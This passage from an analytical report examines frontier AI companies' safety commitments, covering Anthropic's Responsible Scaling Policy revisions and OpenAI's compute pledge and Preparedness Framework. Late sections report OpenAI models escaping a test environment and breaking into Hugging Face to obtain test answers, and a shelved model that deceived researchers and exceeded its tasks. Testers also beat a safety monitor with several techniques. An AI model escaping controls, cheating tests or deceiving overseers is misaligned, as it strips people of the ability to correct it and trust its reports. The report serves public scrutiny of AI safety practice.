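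Because these rankings share sources, agreement among them would be weaker confirmation than agreement among independent rankings. For its index, the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, and used AI Lab Watch's record of safety research. If either source missed something, the index could easily miss it too.

Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* did a more independent check in 2024, asking the first seven White House signatories what they had done to meet their pledges. Wang and colleagues report that six replied and that Heikkilä found more progress on red teaming and watermarks than on sharing information or public reporting. Her article did not rank the companies.

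The institute argues that rankings put pressure on companies. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He noted that five of the nine companies had answered it, after little interest at first. The institute has an interest in believing this about its own index, but research on another ranking gives the idea some support. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of an index that scores technology companies on digital rights. The study drew on internal documents and interviews with companies and civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information they could use.

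Companies may find it easier to answer a survey than to keep an expensive promise. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta completed the institute's survey in 2026, though all four had weakened their promises to pause. xAI, which had answered before, did not reply.

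## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Gallagher considers Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made. Anthropic published it in September 2023, before any other company had a framework of this kind. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. The policy's central promise was to pause if safeguards were not ready. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, before any model had required a pause.

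### How the policy worked

Anthropic built the policy from if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic needed the set of safeguards it had named for that threshold, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic needed ASL-3 safeguards. These had to make it hard for users to get such help and for thieves to steal the model's weights.

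In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that whenever its safeguards fell behind, it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

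But Anthropic itself judged whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also left the safeguards for ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to write them when it understood the dangers better. It initially promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below, but dropped that promise in March 2025.

The policy also had an escape clause. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was heading for imminent global catastrophe. Under the broader October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, Anthropic would admit how dangerous AI, including its own, had become and press the US government to act.

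Anthropic did not follow the policy perfectly even in the first year. It admits on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The missing techniques matter more than the delay because a model tested without them can look safer than it is. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

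### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the risk of the model helping someone build a weapon was low, though it had not established that the model could do so. The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI programs that check what users type and what Claude writes, and block material about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the model's weights, so that a thief would need longer to copy them.

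*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the fullest account of what this took. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into every product, other staff had to deal with customers whom the classifiers blocked by mistake, and partners that sell access to Claude had to run the same checks. Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He writes in his own name, but he is not neutral, since he is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. He believes Claude became harder to trick into helping with these weapons than it would have been without something like the policy.

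This is good evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did, but weaker evidence that the threat of a pause did. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from a publicly declared goal that leaders supported and staff would be embarrassed to miss. Anthropic also describes the costs as reasonable, so the episode doesn't show what the company would have done if the safeguards had been ruinously expensive.

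Anthropic also changed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, eight days before the release for which it had to meet that standard. The standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic sensibly argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the model's restrictions, and much less from a few employees stealing the model. But Karnofsky writes that some people had understood the standard to cover skilled employees with access to the weights, and that meeting such a standard would have been unrealistic in the time available. Under that reading, Anthropic might have had to delay the model.

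### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. The table compares version 3.0 (2026) with the rules it replaced.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready | Anthropic does not train or deploy it, unless the escape clause applies | Anthropic promises a delay only under certain conditions about competitors |
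| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | A requirement at later thresholds, though never clearly defined | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | One threshold at the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and a higher one at a dramatic acceleration of progress | Only the higher threshold |
| Future safety work | No published roadmap | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which are not "hard commitments" |
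| Reports on risk | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some models that only staff use |
| External review | Some input from outside experts | A published outside review if a model is "highly capable" and the public report leaves out important information |

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, and Williams and Freund stress that it lowered none of its existing safeguards. It still has an official responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously, and a yearly outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. The board still approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

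On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold for automated research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a misaligned model. Two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic removed the threshold. It had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the public mainly lost a guarantee of such reports.

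### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which in version 3.0 meant one that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
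- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

It also promises a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts at a similar cost, but not necessarily a delay.

These conditions leave out the most likely emergency, a close race in which some competitors are careful and others are reckless. Anthropic has promised no delay in that case, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. It has also promised none if the race is close and it can't tell how careful its competitors are. Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal of the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could relax them if others were lax, whereas it now begins with looser ones and tightens them if others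 do or if it has a clear lead.

Other companies' frameworks also have conditions about competitors. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but said it would first announce the change and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote the same year that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta built the comparison into its threshold by asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A dangerous model might therefore stay below the threshold if people could already do the same harm with other tools. As written, OpenAI's condition was closest to Anthropic's old escape clause, because it kept the stricter rule as its default.

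### Revisions since February

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, and version 3.4, dated 8 July, was still current on 2 December, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could pause even where the policy did not require it. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Both were modest improvements. In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

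Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, who could then object if the public version hid too much. Version 3.4 (2026) requires that at least 200 employees get the full report and that the rest get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows.

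The same version narrowed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Doubling is a demanding standard. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

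Under version 3.4, the threshold is crossed only if AI pushes progress above its earlier pace. If progress would have slowed without AI, and AI only kept it at its old speed, the threshold would not be crossed, even if progress were much faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic argues that it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and that steady progress is not runaway. The definition fits that purpose, but it requires Anthropic to estimate why progress sped up, and outsiders have little of the evidence. The same threshold determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when both promises of delay can apply. Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon meet this definition.

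The roadmap has been easier to follow. In February Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its own weapons classifiers, by 1 January 2027, at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such flaws. It reported success on 19 October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The goal had a deadline and a standard of comparison, though Anthropic made the comparison itself. Anthropic had met another goal by 2 April, but that goal was only to launch ambitious security projects, which is little evidence that they will work.

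### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced version 3.0. First, its thresholds had proved unclear. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that it was high. This uncertainty made the thresholds a poor way to warn governments. Second, Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers grew, but the US federal government had mostly turned to competitiveness and growth. Third, some later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, the research institute RAND considers protection from the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

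Anthropic also argues in the policy itself that if a careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In remarks Mowshowitz quotes, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that making unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the change was a U-turn.

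Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the old rules were badly designed and had pushed to change them since February 2025. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required security against state-backed thieves, which he believed the company could achieve only by pausing, perhaps for years. Everyone involved knew the consequences of declaring a threshold crossed, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls.

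His admission is stronger evidence against the old policy than any critic's argument, because he was there and had no obvious reason to invent it. The promise depended on honest measurement but penalized the company for it. Some of that pressure remains, although the penalty is now much smaller. A "highly capable" model still requires outside review in some cases, and possibly a delay, so Anthropic still has a reason to conclude that it doesn't have one.

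Competition also explains less than Kaplan's remarks suggest. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer falls behind reckless ones, had "not yet arisen". Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by then.

### Who believed the promise?

Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change early, and he doesn't argue that it should pause merely because it had said it would. But he thinks it broke promises that people relied on and should lose trust as a result. He now treats the company's commitments as "statements of intent" and objects when its staff keep using the word "committed".

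Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, writes in the comments there on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses. A critic once complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger now says he meant only that the text stated the conditions, not that they would never change. Karnofsky says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom, and that his own writings always mentioned escape clauses.

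Habryka is a long-standing critic of Anthropic, and most of the conversations were private, but an Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, largely supports him. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Thomas writes that much of the first version's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, gave "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than was justified. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism. He also says that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 by January 2025. Recruits and the public continued to read the existing promise for about a year while people inside the company worked to replace it.

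Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. Still, they expect the change to make the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They also point out easy commitments that Anthropic didn't make, such as minimum staffing for its roadmap goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models.

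### The document written for California

The Midas Project's complaint, as Gallagher sets it out, concerns the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published just before California's SB 53 took effect in order to comply with it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Only the framework had legal force, so the policy's more detailed promises were not legally binding.

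Anthropic explains in the policy that it wants to focus the document on the most serious risks and meet legal duties elsewhere, partly because laws define "catastrophic risk" in their own ways. This is a good reason to have two documents, but not to leave the safeguards out of the legal one. By Thomas's account, drafts close to version 3.0 were already circulating at the time. Anthropic may have been avoiding a legal duty to keep a promise it expected to drop. That would be prudent, and even honest towards the regulator, but the public had no comparable warning for another two months.

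### Marketing, competition or honesty

The promise was probably more than marketing, though it did have marketing value. It answered critics and helped Anthropic recruit people who worried about AI, and the company withdrew it before it had to give up much to keep it. But in May 2025, Anthropic installed the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 even though nobody could prove that the model had crossed the threshold. A company that wanted only publicity would probably have used that uncertainty as an easy excuse to do nothing.

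The promise may have been sincere but unable to survive competition. Hermle and Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Keeping this one had at first meant irritating some customers, but later it could have meant pausing for several years. But Anthropic's staff did not all mean the same thing by the promise. Some evidently believed they had bound the company, while Karnofsky, who helped invent these policies, says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals.

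Anthropic prefers a third account, in which the new policy is more honest and easier to check. The claim about honesty is largely right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, but claims only that the company's defences are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Few companies are that candid about their products. It is less clear that the policy is easier to check. Outsiders can now read more and compare dated goals with results, but Anthropic still chooses the goals and usually judges for itself whether it has met them. The old rule was less testable than it looked, because it depended on whether a model had crossed a threshold, and Anthropic decided that itself.

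The evidence so far suggests that Anthropic meant the policy as a working target and oversold it as a promise. Its safeguards were real, and any safetywashing lay in letting people believe for more than two years that the policy was binding.

Internal documents could show whether this assessment is too kind or too harsh. If Anthropic's budgets and training schedules from 2023 and 2024 allowed for a pause, its leaders took the possibility seriously. If they were telling investors that a pause would never happen while recruiters cited the promise, the promise was marketing. Draft test results would show whether anyone was overruled after concluding that a model had crossed a threshold. The most informative event under the new policy would be a decision that costs Anthropic money, made after a risk report finds a serious danger or an outside reviewer publicly disagrees with a report.

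Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay is planned to last six weeks while the company strengthens safeguards against unauthorized hacking, but Dario Amodei has said it could last longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 is specifically about hacking, so the pause looks more like a use of the discretion that Anthropic reserved in April than the application of a rule.

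In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes slowing it through laws that would also bind Anthropic's competitors, including limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Delaying a release is also a smaller step than the old policy required, since that policy covered training too. In April, Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and the pause significantly hurt the company. A six-week delay is probably too short to meet that condition.

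## OpenAI's promises on computing power and on releases

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling AI far more capable than people. This promise looked easier to check than Anthropic's promise to pause because it contained a number, while Anthropic's depended on the company's own judgement of how dangerous a model was.

OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to lead this research, under its co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The company hoped to solve the core technical problems within four years.

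### What the 20% covered

OpenAI makes the promise twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It first says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort" ("compute" means computing power), and later adds "over the next four years". The words "to date" limited the promise to computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so it did not cover anything the company bought later.

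OpenAI gave no schedule for providing the computing power it promised. A person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*) that the company never explained whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year.

These readings differ a great deal in cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and that its supply doubled every year, to 800 units in the fourth. The research would then get these shares of the company's total:

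| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 80 |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 2 units a year, then 14 in the last year | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.75% | 20 |
| A fifth of everything OpenAI has | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 300 |

OpenAI never wrote the last version in 2023, but people understandably read its promise that way. In July 2024, five US senators asked the company about "20 percent of its computing resources" in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz. In this example, that reading would require 15 times as much computing power as the least demanding one.

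The announcement was also vague about who would receive the computing power. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected "many teams" to contribute. The announcement was clearer about the purpose of the new team's research, which OpenAI described as additional to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

### Reports that the team never received it

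Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, according to a TechCrunch report carried by OODA Loop.

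About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team had to compete for computing power in the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

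The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. OpenAI probably announced a figure without setting the computing power aside, but the sources' account doesn't prove that it broke its promise. More than three of the four years remained, and the company could in theory have been saving most of the computing power for the end, or giving it to other teams. If it had such a plan, though, it would presumably have told the people leading the research, and Leike would have had little reason to complain about a shortage.

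Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work as its models became more powerful. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. That is a defensible research strategy, but it differs from the one OpenAI announced in 2023.

OpenAI told the senators that it would continue to uphold its promise to put 20% of its computing resources into safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The next day Altman wrote, in a post reproduced by NDTV, that "as we said last july" the company was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company".

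OpenAI had not said that in July 2023. Altman's version is nominally larger, because it is not limited to computing power secured by a certain date, but it is also much easier to satisfy. It would count much of the testing that OpenAI has to do before it can sell a model, as well as work on stopping ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice, which the original announcement had treated as separate. Altman did not say how much computing power any of this work had used.

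In an earlier text for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI had tied the 20% to the Superalignment effort and given a cut-off date of June 2023. Once OpenAI had settled on a schedule, an auditor with access to its records could have checked that version with the kind of measurement Brundage and colleagues proposed. To check the 2024 version, an auditor would first need a definition of "safety efforts".

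### The teams OpenAI closed

OpenAI said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division, where they would not be cut off from other work. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thinks critics have good reason to be sceptical, but the headline's suggestion is plausible. The move could make safety work more central, in Biddle and colleagues' sense, because researchers who work alongside the people training a model may influence it more than a separate team can when managers refuse its requests for computing power.

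But a separate team is also easier for outsiders to track. They can find out who leads it and how many people it has, and they notice if OpenAI closes it. Once its members have joined a larger division, only the company knows how much of their time still goes to the original problem.

OpenAI later closed two smaller groups. It dissolved its AGI Readiness team when the team's senior adviser, Miles Brundage, lead author of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, left after six years. In February 2026 it closed Mission Alignment, a six-person team created 16 months earlier to turn safety principles into daily practice. These details come from Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026). The site is anonymous and openly hostile, so they deserve some caution.

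OpenAI has closed three teams, but it has grown quickly and other teams may do more safety research than before, so the closures don't show that it does less overall. It has also given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research set up by the UK's AI Security Institute. When it announced the grant, OpenAI argued that companies like itself are in a unique position to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power. If so, the computing power it provides to its own researchers matters much more than the grant.

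### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's rules for releasing models are more detailed than its promise about computing power. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that can improve itself, and sets two capability thresholds for each, High and Critical. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is rated High if it would make existing routes to such harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it would create an unprecedented route.

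For hacking, the thresholds work like this:

- **High:** the model removes obstacles that limit cyberattacks today, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model.
- **Critical:** the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

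The Critical rule is a real commitment to pause, and it is strict because OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards when it wrote the rule. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the tests and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can act without the group. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

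So only the board can stop a release that the chief executive wants. Changes to the framework go through the same process as other decisions, so the chief executive can also rewrite the rules that are supposed to restrain him, unless the board objects.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguard

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High for hacking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model completed 80% of the scenarios in a simulated computer network, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and passed the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack challenges in a test run by Irregular, an outside security firm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it took the cautious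 option.

Because of this classification, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations about hacking, and asked heavy users of the model's riskier abilities to prove their identity. It also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence, according to Fortune (2026).

These protections had known weaknesses. Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the main monitor and found six techniques that beat it on every sample request. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that these weaknesses did not justify a delay, because other protections remained and it could fix weaknesses as they appeared. It deserves credit for publishing the results, though they show how much a release decision depends on a company's own view of which protections are adequate.

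The dispute was about a different safeguard. When OpenAI's own staff use a model rated High for hacking ability on a large scale, the framework also calls for protections against misalignment, meant to stop a model that acts deceptively or gets around the company's controls. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It admitted in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use.

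OpenAI answered that it had not needed the extra protections. In a note in the system card, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the protections only when a model combined High hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

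The framework's text partly supports OpenAI. In the table of thresholds, the column describing the risk mentions hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the next column, which lists the required safeguards, has no such condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post from the outside newsletter AI Lab Watch, had already expressed uncertainty about this, concluding that High hacking ability "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards.

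Another part of the framework weakens OpenAI's case. It lists several ways to show that the company has dealt with the risk of misalignment, including using tests of long-range autonomy to show that the model can't act on its own. Including this option makes more sense if the requirement applies to every model rated High for hacking and a lack of autonomy is one way to meet it. On that reading, OpenAI needed good evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and was relying on substitutes.

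OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the model's abilities in opposite ways. It assumed the model was High for hacking because it couldn't tell, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy when it couldn't measure that well. Yet elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI had written that the hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre had also seen the model make progress on difficult problems over tens of hours.

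The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and so violating California's SB 53, which makes such frameworks binding. OpenAI told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*) that it was confident it had complied, and that its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the company's judgement about autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which advocates AI regulation, replied that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous" to him. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

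The Midas Project's reading fits the document better than OpenAI's, though OpenAI's is possible. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose and change their own safety plans. OpenAI could have clarified the rule before the release. By explaining what it had meant only when it released the model, it avoided a delay and the criticism that openly relaxing the rule beforehand would have attracted. However, critics could make such a precise case only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the note.

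### The models that broke out

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to the security test they were taking. They reportedly worked autonomously for days.

In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said the models' break-in looked like Critical hacking ability, which should have halted development. Johnston agreed, but noted that the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and that the flaws the models used might not have been severe enough. The framework's definition of Critical also requires either success against many well-defended systems or a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. A break-in at one company may meet neither condition.

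OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it considered the models Critical, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. The framework gives a Critical finding immediate consequences, so even if a few days was too short for a final answer, outsiders needed to know at least whether OpenAI was continuing to develop the models while it decided. The incident also made it hard for OpenAI to keep justifying leaving out the misalignment safeguards on the grounds that its newest models lacked long-range autonomy.

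OpenAI did limit a model's use that summer without saying that a threshold required it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended staff access to the model, wrote new tests and added monitoring that follows a whole series of actions. Only a limited group of staff had been using the model, so OpenAI probably gave up little by suspending access.

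### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar' for Safety*). The company had planned to release the model in October as a large improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In tests the model did not follow instructions reliably, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

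This is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. The company had a finished or nearly finished product while competitors were releasing their own, and it gave up whatever it had spent preparing the launch. An insincere company could have released the model with a warning in the system card.

The cost was limited, however, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only that month, so customers already had a new model, and it released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving the model may also have been good business. Companies do not want to buy an assistant that opens applications without permission, and after the break-in at Hugging Face, another such incident could have been very expensive for OpenAI. A dangerous but obedient model would have been a harder test, because customers would have gladly paid for it.

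Outsiders also can't check the reason OpenAI gave. They don't know which tests the model failed, by how much, or whether OpenAI released an earlier model with similar results. Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, which critics can examine, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex, but a shelved model usually has no such report. The reported failures are specific and embarrassing, so OpenAI is less likely to have invented them to cover an ordinary delay. OpenAI has since agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company, and they may be able to see such results.

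OpenAI's leaders seem to have made the decision at their own discretion, as Anthropic's did two months later when they delayed a release. OpenAI's decision does not appear to have followed from a threshold in its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version sets thresholds by what a model can do, and disobedience is mainly a reason to strengthen the safeguards. Leaders at both companies could relax a rule, and they could also be stricter than it required.

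### What departing staff can tell outsiders

Much of what outsiders know about the 20% promise came from people who worked at OpenAI. Their accounts are valuable because staff can see budgets, draft reports and arguments that the company never publishes. But the people who leave and speak are not a representative sample of its staff.

Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, 20 of whom think it is reckless. Over a year, 10 of those 20 leave, along with 4 of the other 80. Of the 14 who left, 71% think the company is reckless, compared with only 12% of the 86 who stayed. A journalist who interviews only former staff will therefore overestimate the original share of 20%, while one who interviews only current staff will underestimate it.

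Money can also distort the evidence in OpenAI's favor. Until May 2024 OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement not to criticize it, and they risked losing their vested shares if they refused to sign or broke the agreement. Altman said he had not known about the threat to take back shares, was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company later told the senators that it would not enforce the agreements unless both sides had promised not to criticize each other. The silence of people who left before May 2024 is therefore weak evidence that they were satisfied. Current staff also have a reason to stay quiet, because they have jobs and shares to protect.

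Selection matters less when a witness describes a particular fact that other people could confirm or deny, as Leike did when he said his team struggled to get computing power. Kahn's sources supported his account, and so did William Saunders, another former employee. In written testimony to the US Senate, Saunders said the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (Saunders, 2024). Even if these witnesses were all unhappy with OpenAI, that wouldn't explain why they described the same shortage. OpenAI could have answered them by publishing figures.

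David Robinson's complaint is harder to use because it is so general. Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). Few people were better placed to compare the company's published account of a model with what its staff had found, but "broken" on its own doesn't tell a reader which reports to distrust. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. It could point to GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had shelved only days earlier, though a company with a poor safety culture can still make a good decision about one model.

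The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic that month and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Working at Anthropic gave Coxon inside knowledge of that company but not of OpenAI. The extinction warning depends less on such knowledge, and people who stayed at Anthropic share some of the worry. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Coxon and Hubinger may therefore disagree less about the danger than about whether a responsible person should keep working at Anthropic.

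### Whether to leave or stay

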